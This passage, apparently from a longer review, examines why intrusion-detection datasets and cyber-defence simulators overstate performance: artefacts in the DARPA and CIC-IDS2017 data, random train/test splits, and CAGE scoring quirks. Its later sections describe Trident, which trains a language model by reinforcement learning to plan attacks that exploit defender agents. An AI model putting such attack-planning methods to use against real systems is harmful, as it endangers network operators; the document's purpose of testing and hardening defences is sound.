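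The laboratory instead built a private network that imitated the traffic between a small air force base and the internet. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers, who sent email, browsed copies of real websites and logged in to remote computers. Some of the emails were random text with the same frequencies of words and word pairs as about 10,000 real messages. A few physical machines appeared on the network as thousands. The researchers then launched more than 300 scripted attacks of 38 types. Each type took between a week and a month to develop. The researchers knew when every attack happened, so they could label the data.

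Six research groups tuned their detectors on seven weeks of labelled traffic and ran them on two weeks of unlabelled traffic. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected between 63% and 93% of the kinds of attack that appeared in the training traffic. They missed about half of the new attacks that disrupted services or let outsiders into a machine.

A second round in 1999 used 58 attack types and included Windows machines among the targets (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000, *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*). The 1998 traffic also supplied the data for the KDD Cup 1999, a machine-learning competition whose dataset researchers still cite widely.

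### Nobody had checked the normal traffic

The background traffic matters as much as the attacks, because all false alarms come from it. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, found no published evidence that detectors would raise false alarms at the same rate on the simulated traffic as on real traffic. The laboratory said its traffic resembled that of real bases, but gave few of the statistics behind this comparison.

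McHugh gave several reasons to doubt the resemblance. Four days of the training data averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. Real traffic also contains a lot of "crud", such as malformed packets and sudden floods from faulty software, which can look like attacks. McHugh found no sign that the simulation included it. In the test data, 45 attacks targeted one machine and another 40 targeted two others, so a detector that watched only those machines would have had fewer false alarms.

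None of this proved the results wrong. McHugh asked whether the artificial set-up mattered and answered "Perhaps and perhaps not", placing the burden of proof on the experimenters.

### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, settled the question for the 1999 data by building a detector that should have been useless. It checks one byte, which has 256 possible values, in the packet that opens each incoming connection. During training on attack-free traffic, it records which values occur. Afterwards, it raises an alarm when it detects a new value, unless it has already detected a new value in the past minute.

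The researchers tested the detector on different bytes, first using only simulated traffic and then adding an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server. The table shows how many of 177 attacks the detector caught.

| Byte | Simulated: attacks detected | Simulated: false alarms | Mixed: attacks detected | Mixed: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
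| Source address, fourth byte | 71 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Source address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Time to live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1,664 |

The best version detected 45% of the attacks. In the official evaluation, with a limit of 100 false alarms, the top four systems had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to find.

The source address helped detect attacks because the simulated base had so few visitors. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections in the attack-free weeks, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. An unfamiliar address after that usually belonged to an attacker. On a public website, a new address usually belongs to an ordinary new visitor. The real server had 24,924 visiting addresses, more than half of which first appeared in the second half of the recording.

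The time-to-live value is a counter that each router lowers by one, so that lost packets eventually expire. In the simulation, attack packets often arrived with a value one lower than that of normal packets. Mahoney and Chan attribute this to the laboratory's use of different physical machines to generate attacks and background traffic, even when both carried the same address. Seven unrelated attacks had values of 126 or 253, which never appeared in the training traffic.

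The official test used traffic from later weeks than the training data, and 40 of its 58 attack types were new, but such a weak detector could still do well on it. The laboratory kept the same set-up throughout, and the artefact depended on which machine sent the packets rather than on the attack, so new attacks from the same machine were as easy to spot as old ones.

### From a perfect score to chance

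A small example, simplified from the time-to-live artefact, shows how far performance can fall. Suppose a simulator produces a million connections, including 100 attacks. Every attack has a time-to-live value of 126, and no normal connection does. The rule "raise an alarm at 126" detects all 100 attacks without a false alarm.

On a real network, the value depends on the sender's operating system and on how many routers the packet has passed. Suppose that 2% of connections arrive with a value of 126, whether or not they are attacks. The same rule now detects 2 of 100 attacks and raises 19,998 false alarms. An alarm tells the operator nothing, as Bayes' rule makes clear:

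odds of an attack after an alarm = odds before × P(126 | attack) / P(126 | normal).

In the simulator the last ratio is infinite. On the real network it is 0.02/0.02 = 1, so a connection that triggers an alarm is no more likely to be an attack than any other.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks detected and the share of normal connections let through. It falls from 1 to (0.02 + 0.98)/2 = 0.5, the same as random guessing. Generating another million connections in the same simulator would not help, because they would have the same artefact.

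An attacker can also remove some giveaways. In the 1999 data, the only email connections that skipped the usual opening greeting came from two attacks. Mahoney and Chan point out that the attacker could add the greeting, because neither attack depends on leaving it out.

### Mixing in real traffic

Mahoney and Chan proposed keeping the simulated attacks but adding real background traffic. They changed the timestamps so that the real packets seemed to arrive during the simulation. If a field takes r_S different values in the simulated traffic and r_R in the real traffic, the number in the mixture, r_M, satisfies

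max(r_S, r_R) ≤ r_M ≤ r_S + r_R.

The simulated traffic had 9 time-to-live values and the real traffic had 177, so a mixture of the two has between 177 and 186. This makes the mixture about as varied as the real traffic, so the simulated background doesn't need to be removed.

They tested this on LERAD, a detector that learns rules about which values usually occur together. On the simulated data, it detected 87 attacks at 100 false alarms. The researchers judged 49 of these detections legitimate, meaning that they relied on something the attack plausibly required. On one of the mixed datasets, LERAD detected only 30 attacks, but 25 of those detections were legitimate. Mixing raised the legitimate share from 56% to 83% but cut the number of legitimate detections by about half.

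Another detector, SPADE, was a useful control because its settings determine which fields it examines. At 200 false alarms, a version that used source addresses made six detections on simulated traffic but only one or two on mixed traffic. A version that used only destination addresses and ports made eight on simulated traffic and between seven and nine on mixed traffic. Detections therefore fell sharply only in the version that relied on the suspected artefact.

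This method works only where there is enough real traffic of the right kind. The university server had no traffic from telnet, an old remote login protocol, so mixing could not hide any artefacts in the simulated telnet sessions. Mixing also brings back the privacy problem that led Lincoln Laboratory to simulate traffic. If every group mixes in its own confidential traffic, outsiders can't reproduce the results.

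### The same problem in newer data

Researchers kept using the DARPA data long after these findings. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) described the 1999 set as widely used despite its known artefacts, and also found extreme variation over time in the data.

In 2017 the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity released CIC-IDS2017 to correct the faults of earlier datasets. The normal traffic came from software trained on real people's network use, and the attacks came from tools run on a schedule. The dataset contains about 2.8 million flows, each a list of roughly 80 statistics about one connection, such as its duration and number of packets.

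*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) examined the raw packets and the program that converted them into flows. The program treated a connection as finished when one side signalled that it had no more to send, although a connection ends only when both sides have done so. It recorded the remaining packets as a separate flow with the same label. These meaningless fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. A classifier could tell the fragments of different attacks apart by details of the tools that produced them.

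The labels were also unreliable. Any flow between an attacker's machine and its victim during the scheduled period was labelled an attack, even if the attacker sent nothing. One tool, Hulk, was meant to overload a web server by keeping connections open, but its requests made the server close them, so the attack did not work. The dataset still included about 230,000 examples of it, which classifiers detected almost perfectly.

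Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows and relabelled attack flows in which the attacker had sent no data. They then trained one random forest classifier on the original data and another on the corrected data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected. A perfect score is 1.

| Type of attack | Original flows | Corrected flows | Original F1 | Corrected F1 |
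|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing website passwords | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Average weighted by class size | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weighted average stayed at 0.99 because normal traffic dominates it, so a researcher who reported only that number would have missed the problem. In the botnet class, two in three connection attempts by infected machines had been rejected, and the classifier had learned to recognise rejected connections. The corrected score of 0.99 may not be much more trustworthy, because the classifier then relied partly on the absence of the packets that signal a rejection.

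Later audits found more errors. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances it makes* identifies further flaws in the dataset's labels and recorded traffic. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reviewed both CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, and Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) manually examined seven highly cited datasets in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) notes that labelling by time and address makes such mistakes likely. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes a wider problem in security research, identifying ten common pitfalls that can make a system look better than it is.

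The first release of *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a dataset of real and simulated measurements for detecting attacks on water systems, had a simpler error. A classifier scored 0.996 on it, but the labels came from a threshold rule applied to eight of the classifier's own inputs, so the classifier only had to rediscover that rule. *AquaSense-ICS* reports the problem and switches to tasks whose labels do not come from the inputs.

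Generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling a sample, do not solve this problem by themselves. If a model trained on the original CIC-IDS2017 imitated it faithfully, about a quarter of its output would be meaningless fragments. The model would still score well on a test of how closely its output resembles the original data.

### Separating the training and test data

Many of the near-perfect results come from splitting a dataset at random. An attack tool can produce thousands of almost identical flows, and a random split puts some in the training data and others in the test data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) gives an idea of the repetition. Removing exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from a corrected CIC-IDS2017 left 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' version.

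Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, compared random splits with tests that held out whole attack campaigns, or whole days where the data did not identify campaigns. On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 score for separating attacks from normal traffic was 0.997 with a random split and 0.596 with held-out campaigns. Some held-out campaigns used tools absent from the training data, which makes the test strict, but real attackers change tools too. On a corrected version of the data, the best score with held-out campaigns was 0.949. That version kept only successful attacks, which may have made the task easier.

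Campos also trained detectors on one year's data and tested them on the other's. The table gives balanced accuracy for two methods that combine many decision trees, using the best setting tried for each held-out test.

| Training data | Test data | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Held-out 2017 campaigns | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Corrected 2017 data | Held-out 2017 campaigns | 0.93 | 0.95 |
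| CIC-IDS2018 | Held-out 2018 campaigns | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | CIC-IDS2018 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

XGBoost performed close to chance when trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data. But the random forest trained on the 2017 data did as well on the 2018 data as one trained on other 2018 campaigns. Much of the apparent fall from near-perfect scores therefore comes from no longer splitting training and test data at random, and occurs even when the network stays the same.

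The choice of measure also affects how good a detector appears. In the 2018 data as Campos prepared them, 58% of flows were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.73. The random forest trained on 2017 data scored only slightly better, at 0.78.

Testing on held-out campaigns cannot reveal an artefact that all the campaigns share. On UNSW-NB15, another synthetic dataset, Campos's random forest still had a balanced accuracy of 99.3% with held-out campaigns. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a random forest reached 95.08% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% on TON_IoT, but that performance dropped sharply when the training and test data came from different datasets. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons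 and describes such failures as a recurring problem in intrusion detection.

If a detector does poorly on a second dataset, the result doesn't identify the cause, because normal traffic differs between networks too. A good result can be misleading if both datasets have the same flaw. Engelen and colleagues found the same flow-construction errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor, so a detector that relies on those errors could score well on both.

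Testing a detector on later real traffic can show how soon it needs retraining. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) notes that traffic datasets quickly become obsolete because networks change. The test is much less informative when the later traffic comes from an unchanged simulator, as in the one-byte detector example.

### Looking for shortcuts before deployment

A developer can look for suspicious features before training anything complicated. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) gives a formula for how well a single feature predicts the label. For each value of the feature, guess the most common class among the examples with that value. If L is the share of correct guesses and m is the share of the largest class in the whole dataset, the adjusted score is

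L* = (L − m) / (1 − m).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 connections are normal and 100 are attacks. If every attack and no normal connection has a time-to-live value of 126, L = 1 and L* = 1. If 2% of each class has that value, the best guess is always "normal", so L = 0.9 and L* = 0.

A high score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the feature is an artefact, since some attacks do have a distinctive feature. Any feature with a different value for every connection, such as an identification number, automatically scores 1. The check can also miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of features.

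Explanation methods can find some of those combinations. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, which approximates a trained model with a decision tree that a person can read. Jacobs and colleagues used it on published models to show how practitioners can identify shortcuts, spurious correlations and failures on unfamiliar data. Engelen and colleagues used a simpler measure of which features mattered most. For Slowhttptest, an attack that sends web requests in slow fragments, they found that the classifier trained on corrected data had begun to use the time between packets, as a human analyst would, although the F1 score had hardly changed.

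These methods still need someone who knows which features make sense. Campos removed internet addresses and other features likely to reveal the label, but a classifier still detected many of the cross-site scripting attacks in CIC-IDS2018. These attacks can normally be recognised from the text of a web request, which the flow data omit. Campos suspects that the classifier learned some peculiarity of how the attacks were simulated, such as packet timing.

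### The case for shared synthetic data

Lippmann and colleagues modelled their evaluation on DARPA's yearly speech-recognition tests, which had helped researchers compare methods and helped newcomers enter the field. Before the DARPA datasets, groups usually tested one detector on a few attacks or on confidential data. Despite his criticism of the datasets, McHugh acknowledged that no other substantial body of data allowed repeatable comparisons. Public collections of real traffic were a poor substitute because their owners had removed packet contents to protect privacy.

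An artefact in simulated traffic can help one detector more than another, so comparisons between detectors need care. On simulated traffic, LERAD detected about eleven times as many attacks as SPADE's default version, despite being allowed half as many false alarms. On mixed traffic, it detected about four times as many. The ranking from simulated traffic was correct, but the difference between the detectors was greatly exaggerated.

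Researchers can also repair public datasets. Engelen and colleagues chose CIC-IDS2017 partly because its creators had documented how they made it. The original packets were available, so Engelen and colleagues could rebuild the flows. They released the corrected dataset and a corrected version of the program that had caused many of the errors.

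## Network defence agents and the attackers they were trained on

Network defence agents are policies, usually trained by reinforcement learning, that decide how to respond to an intrusion, such as by isolating a machine, deleting a malicious program or wiping the machine and starting again. An intrusion detector only raises an alarm, and a person deciding what to do next may be too slow, because an intruder can cross a network in minutes. The agents can't be trained on a fixed dataset of recorded traffic, because what happens next depends on what the agent does. They need a simulator that includes an attacker and responds to their actions.

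### The CybORG simulator and the CAGE challenges

The most widely used simulator is CybORG, which is the basis for a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. MiniCAGE, the small office network in the first section, is a faster copy of the second challenge, CAGE 2.

CAGE 2 has 13 machines in three groups: users' computers, company servers, and an operational network with one critical server. The attacker starts on a user's computer and works towards that server. According to *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022), the defender can at each step do nothing, monitor the network, analyse a machine, remove malicious software from it, restore it to a clean state or set up a decoy service. A simulated user causes false alarms. The defender loses points according to how much access the attacker has to each machine, and also loses points for each restoration, so a perfect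 score is zero.

The attacker follows one of two scripts. B-line starts with knowledge of the network and goes straight to the critical server. Meander has to explore, and tries to take over each group of machines before moving to the next. The final score is the sum of the results against each attacker in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps. A defender that did nothing scored −3,112, and the winning agent, from Cardiff University, scored −54.6.

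The best entries had almost no room to improve. Wolk and colleagues trained a comparison agent that received no false alarms, missed no attacks and knew which attack script it faced, and it scored −54.7. Their own entry, which came second, scored better than this agent against B-line. They think this is because B-line follows a fixed path, which a defender can anticipate without a clear view of the attacker.

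CAGE 4 is larger and less predictable. Five agents each defend part of a network whose size changes between episodes, and each episode lasts 500 steps. The attacker picks its actions at random, using a table of probabilities for each stage of an attack. The defenders lose points when simulated users can't work or reach services, and when the attacker disrupts operations. Defenders that do nothing lose about 6,593 points.

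Researchers usually compare new CAGE 4 agents with KEEP, which represents the network as a graph, or H-MARL Expert, which uses a hand-written rule to coordinate several specialised policies. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) points out that these two agents became the reference defenders because their developers released them. KEEP came fifth in the competition, and none of the four teams above it published code or a trained agent.

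### Faults in the network and faults in the task

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated and real networks, including their machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from turning network defence into a learning task with time steps, observations, actions and a reward.

Training an agent on a live network with real users and intruders would remove the virtualisation gap but not the modelling gap. A developer who replaces an abstract network with virtual machines running real software therefore still has to check the reward and the timing, and the change doesn't improve the simulated attacker either. CAGE has had trouble with both gaps: its scripted attackers are a weakness in the virtual network, and some of its least visible rules concern how the simulator passes orders to agents.

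### What happens when only the attacker changes

The mildest test trains an agent against one CAGE 2 script and evaluates it against the other. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, found that an agent trained only on Meander scored −15.9 against B-line over 100 steps, and one trained only on B-line scored −20.8 against Meander. They don't report these agents' scores against the attackers they trained on, but specialist agents of the Cardiff type, tested against familiar attackers in the same paper, scored −13.2 and −16.3, so switching attackers can't have lowered the scores much. Both scripts target the same server and differ mainly in how they reach it, which may explain the small effect.

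King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave each scripted attacker a 50% chance of doing nothing at every step. This should have made the defender's job easier, but in the worst case the Cardiff agent's loss rose by 1,982%, to about 21 times its previous level. That agent consists of one policy for the B-line attacker, another for Meander and a rule that chooses between them. When Meander slowed down, the rule chose the policy for B-line. The agent had learned to tell the two programs apart by signs that became unreliable when their pace changed.

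King and colleagues' own agent lost half as much as before to the slower B-line attacker and about the same as before to the slower Meander attacker. They credit the agent's graph representation. But the agent was also a single policy trained on both attackers, so it had no selection rule that could fail, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

In CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues wrote a harsher attacker by changing six of the eight rows in the standard attacker's table and adding a preference for certain targets. It has the same actions but gains control of machines sooner and spends more of its time causing disruption. Against it, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843, so each lost about six times as much as before.

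Most of this came from the target preference. With only the table changed, KEEP scored −317. As Rice and colleagues strengthened the preference in stages, its score fell to −325, −539, −773, −928 and finally −1,116. The standard attacker chooses its targets at random, and probably few designers would have considered that an important assumption.

A harsher attacker hurts any defender, so not all of the extra loss comes from KEEP's own weaknesses. Rice and colleagues' figures imply that a simple rule-based defender that could see which machines were really compromised would score about −275 against the harsher attacker. No real defender has that information, and one that did could score higher by combining more of the available actions, so −275 is a point of comparison and not an upper limit. Nobody knows how much of the extra loss KEEP could have avoided using only its own observations.

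Testing KEEP against a few more hand-written attackers might not have exposed the problem. Rice and colleagues tried eight others, and KEEP scored better against seven of them than against the standard one.

### Attackers trained to beat one defender

Those eight scripts came from Trident, a system for testing network defenders. In *TRIDENT*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) used the system to train a language model to plan attacks inside the simulator. One model summarises the logs of earlier attacks, a second proposes a strategy, and a third turns it into a program that controls the simulated attacker for a whole episode. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the second model, which is rewarded when the program reaches milestones such as disrupting a system.

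The researchers trained a separate planner against each of four CAGE 4 defenders.

| Defender | Score against the standard attacker | Score against the trained attacker | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −850 | 541% |
| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −2,242 | 138% |
| Five independently trained agents | −171 | −1,717 | 903% |

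The average increase is 628%. The second version of H-MARL lost an extra 1,301 points, compared with 717 for H-MARL Expert. It looks robust in percentage terms only because it was already doing badly.

The four defenders finished in the same order against the trained attackers as against the standard one. The usual benchmark therefore ranked these agents correctly but gave little idea of how much each could lose. Synthetic traffic had a similar effect on the comparison of intrusion detectors in the previous section.

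Weaker attackers would have made the defenders look much more robust. The same planner without training raised losses by 183% on average, even though the researchers excluded its failed programs but counted the trained planner's. An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which chose one action at a time, raised them by only 36% and did worse than the standard script against the second version of H-MARL. In Cyberwheel, another simulator, the ordinary learner did slightly better than the language model, and both eliminated essentially all of the defender's reward. A developer who had tried only one way of training attackers could have drawn the wrong conclusion in either simulator.

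As with the Go adversaries, these results are lower bounds on how exploitable the defenders are. The planner is small, with 7 billion parameters, and it learned to reach the attacker's milestones rather than to lower the defender's score directly. Rice and colleagues' hand-written attacker does almost as much damage to H-MARL Expert, which suggests that finding a serious weakness did not require much skill.

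### Orders that vanish and still cost a point

Restoring a machine in CAGE 4 takes five steps, and the agent responsible can do nothing else during them. If it receives another order in that time, the simulator discards the order without an error message. If the discarded order was to restore a machine, the simulator also deducts one point from the team's score, as it does for a restoration that goes ahead. According to the documentation, agents should wait until an action finishes, but the observations it describes do not include whether an agent is busy, and its reward tables omit the deduction.

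KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem because their developers added a check for busy agents. When Rice and colleagues switched off KEEP's check, its average score fell by 99.58 points, from −187.3 to −286.9. Penalties for discarded orders account for the entire difference. Switching off H-MARL's check lowered its score by 145.98 points, although its agents carried out the same actions with and without the check at every step of all 100 test episodes.

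A supervised version of KEEP shows that a team's score can change greatly even when its agents behave identically. Rice and colleagues added a rule that looks up which machines are really compromised and orders their restoration. When the rule sent its orders immediately, it issued about 402 per episode, of which about 74 took effect, and the team scored 333 points below KEEP alone. When the rule waited until each agent was free, the agents took exactly the same actions as before in every episode, but the score was 327 points higher. Someone who saw only the first score would have concluded that accurate information about the intruder made the defence much worse.

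For a month, the discarded orders misled Rice and colleagues into concluding that H-MARL's design made it harder to direct than KEEP. They had compared how well each defender responded to supervision under the harsher attacker, using a version of the rule that gives orders less often. That version recovered 49% of the extra loss for KEEP but only 14% for H-MARL. H-MARL's agents were busy more of the time, so more of their orders were discarded. When orders were held until agents were free, the rule recovered 67% for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL.

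The penalty also affects agents that wait their turn, since they incur it for each restoration they carry out. It makes up 41% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker and accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL. Penalising downtime is reasonable, but a reader can't tell from the published scores that most of H-MARL's lead comes from smaller restoration penalties.

The check also matters in training, for a different reason. KEEP's training program skips the steps when an agent is busy and credits any reward from them to the agent's next decision. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with and without the check, using the same four random seeds. After 100 rounds, the agents trained without it scored higher in all four pairs. After 400, they scored lower in all four, by 82 to 460 points, even when the researchers restored the check for the test. KEEP's published training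 instructions do not mention the choice to train with or without the check.

### How much of a score is luck

KEEP assigns a probability to each action and draws one at random. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the network but not for these draws, so running the same test twice gives different scores.

Rice and colleagues repeated the same 100 episodes with four sets of draws. The standard deviation was 59.4 points between repeats of an episode and 21.0 between different episodes, so the policy's own draws account for

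59.4² / (59.4² + 21.0²) = 88.9%

of the variance in an episode's outcome. The other 11.1% comes from differences between the simulated networks. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%, because a few episodes vary enormously.

Averaging over 100 episodes reduces the standard error to about 6.3 points, which is small enough to separate KEEP from H-MARL. But the top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart, a gap too small to show which was better if their scores are as noisy as KEEP's. When Rice and colleagues removed the randomness from KEEP's choices by making it always take its most probable action, its score dropped to −552.

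Scores also vary by chance between training runs. Three new copies of KEEP, trained for 2,000 rounds with different seeds, scored −317, −219 and −190. The released version scores about −191, so someone who follows the same procedure could get an equally good defender or one that loses two-thirds more.

### The reward as an assumption

Even a perfectly documented reward contains judgements about what matters, such as how many lost laptops are as bad as one lost server.

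In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared the standard CAGE 2 reward, which combines many penalties, with much simpler ones. Their best simple reward for MiniCAGE gives one point for each step on which no machine is compromised and the attacker is still confined to the users' part of the network. They trained 25 agents with each reward and judged them by what happened to the machines.

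| Measure | Simple reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines per step | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| The same, in the worst 5% of evaluations | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Times per episode the attacker gained high-level access to a company server | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Times per episode it gained such access in the operational network | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Times per episode it disrupted the critical server | 0.28 | 0.03 |

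Agents trained with the simple reward confined intruders to the users' computers and restored machines less often, even though the reward did not penalise restoring. Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards tied to the defender's goal should be the default. The evidence for this is strong in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator, where the best simple reward left an average of 2.0 machines compromised, compared with 6.2 for a reward with many penalties.

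The case for the simple reward is weaker in MiniCAGE. Its average advantage is small, its worst cases are worse, and the attacker disrupted the critical server about nine times as often as under the standard reward. An organisation that cares mainly about that server should prefer the standard reward. The guard in the first section had the same problem, because training cannot correct a wrong value for site B.

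The simplest reward can also fail. Agents that lost a point only when the attacker disrupted the critical server left an average of 2.77 machines compromised per step. As an agent trained this way improves, it encounters fewer disruptions and has less to learn from.

Bates and colleagues counted compromised machines directly because the usual score can miss an attack. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the simulator calculates the reward only after the network is clean again. A real intruder might already have copied the data. The order of moves also matters. In Yawning Titan, defenders trained with the best simple reward left 0.9 machines compromised when the attacker always moved first, and 4.5 when the order varied.

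### Mixing attackers and combining policies

The easiest remedy is to train against several attackers. Wolk and colleagues switched at random between the B-line and Meander attackers so that the defender could not specialise. King and colleagues found that an agent trained on both did slightly better against Meander than one trained on Meander alone, so adding attackers need not weaken the defence against a familiar one.

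Wolk and colleagues also combined policies by majority vote. Seven policies trained with different settings together scored −58.6 in CAGE 2, compared with −69.9 for their best single policy. A combination of 37 policies scored −57.1 and took about 28 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for most purposes. But these gains were measured against B-line and Meander. All their approaches did worse against an unfamiliar attacker, even though it was less efficient than the attackers used in training.

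Two scripts are a very small sample of possible attackers, and the defender may learn little about other attackers from scripts that share a goal and a set of actions. Hicks and colleagues recommend using attackers that act partly at random, switch strategy and adapt to the defender.

### Policies that tolerate a new layout

Most early agents received the state of the network as a fixed list. Such an agent may learn that the ninth entry is the critical server without learning what makes a server critical. If an administrator reorders the list, the agent defends the wrong machines.

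A graph-based policy instead treats each machine as a node and each connection as a link. It applies the same calculation to every node, combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, and then scores each possible action on that node. The order of the nodes makes no difference, and a new machine only adds more scores to compare.

Ramamurthy and Dhir tested agents on CAGE 2 before and after shuffling its machines. Against B-line, a standard agent's score fell from −13 to −699, while their graph-based agent scored −42 both times. The graph-based agent did much worse than the standard one on the original layout, and it needed three to ten times as much training as other leading agents. King and colleagues' best graph-based agent gave up less performance. It scored −60.1 in the full CAGE 2 competition test, close to Cardiff's −54.6, and its score changed by less than 2% when they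 shuffled the machines.

These agents can handle only limited change. Adding or removing one machine barely affected King and colleagues' agents, but adding eight user computers, which nearly doubled the number of targets, caused them difficulty. When Ramamurthy and Dhir trained versions of their agent on more and more layouts, the best version's score fell from −48 with 128 layouts to −132 with 256 and −178 with 1,024.

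Good results on a large network can also come from a weak attacker. When Ramamurthy and Dhir expanded CAGE 2 to 1,000 machines, their agent scored −2.4 against Meander, far better than on the original 13. They take this as a sign of how hard it is to write a good attacker for a large network, rather than as evidence of a strong defender.

An agent that copes with new network layouts can still be vulnerable to new attackers. KEEP is King and colleagues' graph-based agent for CAGE 4, where the layout changes every episode. It had the largest percentage increase in loss of the four defenders that Trident attacked.

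### Training against stronger attackers

If scripted attackers are too weak, the obvious next step is to train defenders against learned ones. Hicks and colleagues recommend letting attackers and defenders improve together. Masukawa and colleagues propose using Trident for this purpose and have released more than 13,000 records of simulated attacks, but they have not yet trained a defender with Trident.

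The closest measurement comes from Rice and colleagues, who continued training KEEP against their harsher attacker. Three runs improved its average score by 26, 72 and 109 points, when it was losing more than 1,100. Against a milder version of the attacker, one run improved the score by 70 points and the other two lowered it by 52 and 124. The attacker was fixed, so these runs do not test two sides learning together. KEEP's training program also wastes data, since it learns from only five of every 25 episodes it generates. Even with these limitations, the results give little reason to expect a defender to recover quickly once a stronger attacker joins its training.

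The right test for this remedy is to train a new attacker against the finished defender, as researchers did in Go. A defender that had learned only to beat Trident's current planners could fail this test, as the hardened Go programs did.

### Rules for reporting scores

Rice and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score should disclose five things:

- which version of the defender they tested, and whether they retrained it
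- how many episodes and which random seeds they used, and what the reported spread measures
- the scenario and the scoring rule
- the attacker
- whether counts of actions refer to orders given or orders carried out.

They examined five published comparisons and found that none supplied even the first four. One compares a team of seven defending agents with teams of five, so the scenarios differ. Another reports that repairs are accurate 71% of the time for its own agent and 61% for KEEP, but doesn't define accuracy. Rice and colleagues measured KEEP's accuracy at 46% when a repair counts as correct only if an intruder was on the machine, and at 72% when an earlier alert is enough.

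A checklist can't make a defender stronger, and the simulator also needs repairs. Rice and colleagues want it to reject orders to busy agents explicitly, show which agents are busy and apply action penalties only to orders it accepts. Such repairs would make new scores incomparable with old ones. In 2024, a user reported a related inconsistency in how CAGE 4 tracks rewards, and the maintainers said they would probably change the documentation instead of the code to keep scores comparable.

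### Intruders that no simulator has supplied

Every attacker in these experiments chooses from a short list of actions written by the simulator's designers. Trident's planner can combine these actions in new ways, but it can't exploit a flaw in a program that CybORG doesn't contain, or phone an employee and ask for a password. The measured losses therefore come only from attackers limited to the listed actions. None of these studies used a human attacker, so it is unknown how the same defenders would do against a person without that limit.

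The simulators also don't show how much the defence would disrupt work for the people who use the network. CAGE 4 deducts points when simulated users can't work, but its designers also chose how many points to deduct. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation whose working network uses a response policy learned by reinforcement learning. The few attempts to move such agents out of simulation, which the next section covers, have mostly used small test networks.

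## Network defence agents moved from simulators to working networks

Emulation means running real software on virtual machines instead of modelling it. An emulated network produces real log files, delays and failures, so it can reveal mistakes that don't show up in a simulator. However, the users and attackers are usually still programs. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) used 37 machines for their own test and found only a handful of earlier studies that had trained and tested learned defenders on emulated networks, all with fewer than ten machines.

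### A Swedish test network under attack

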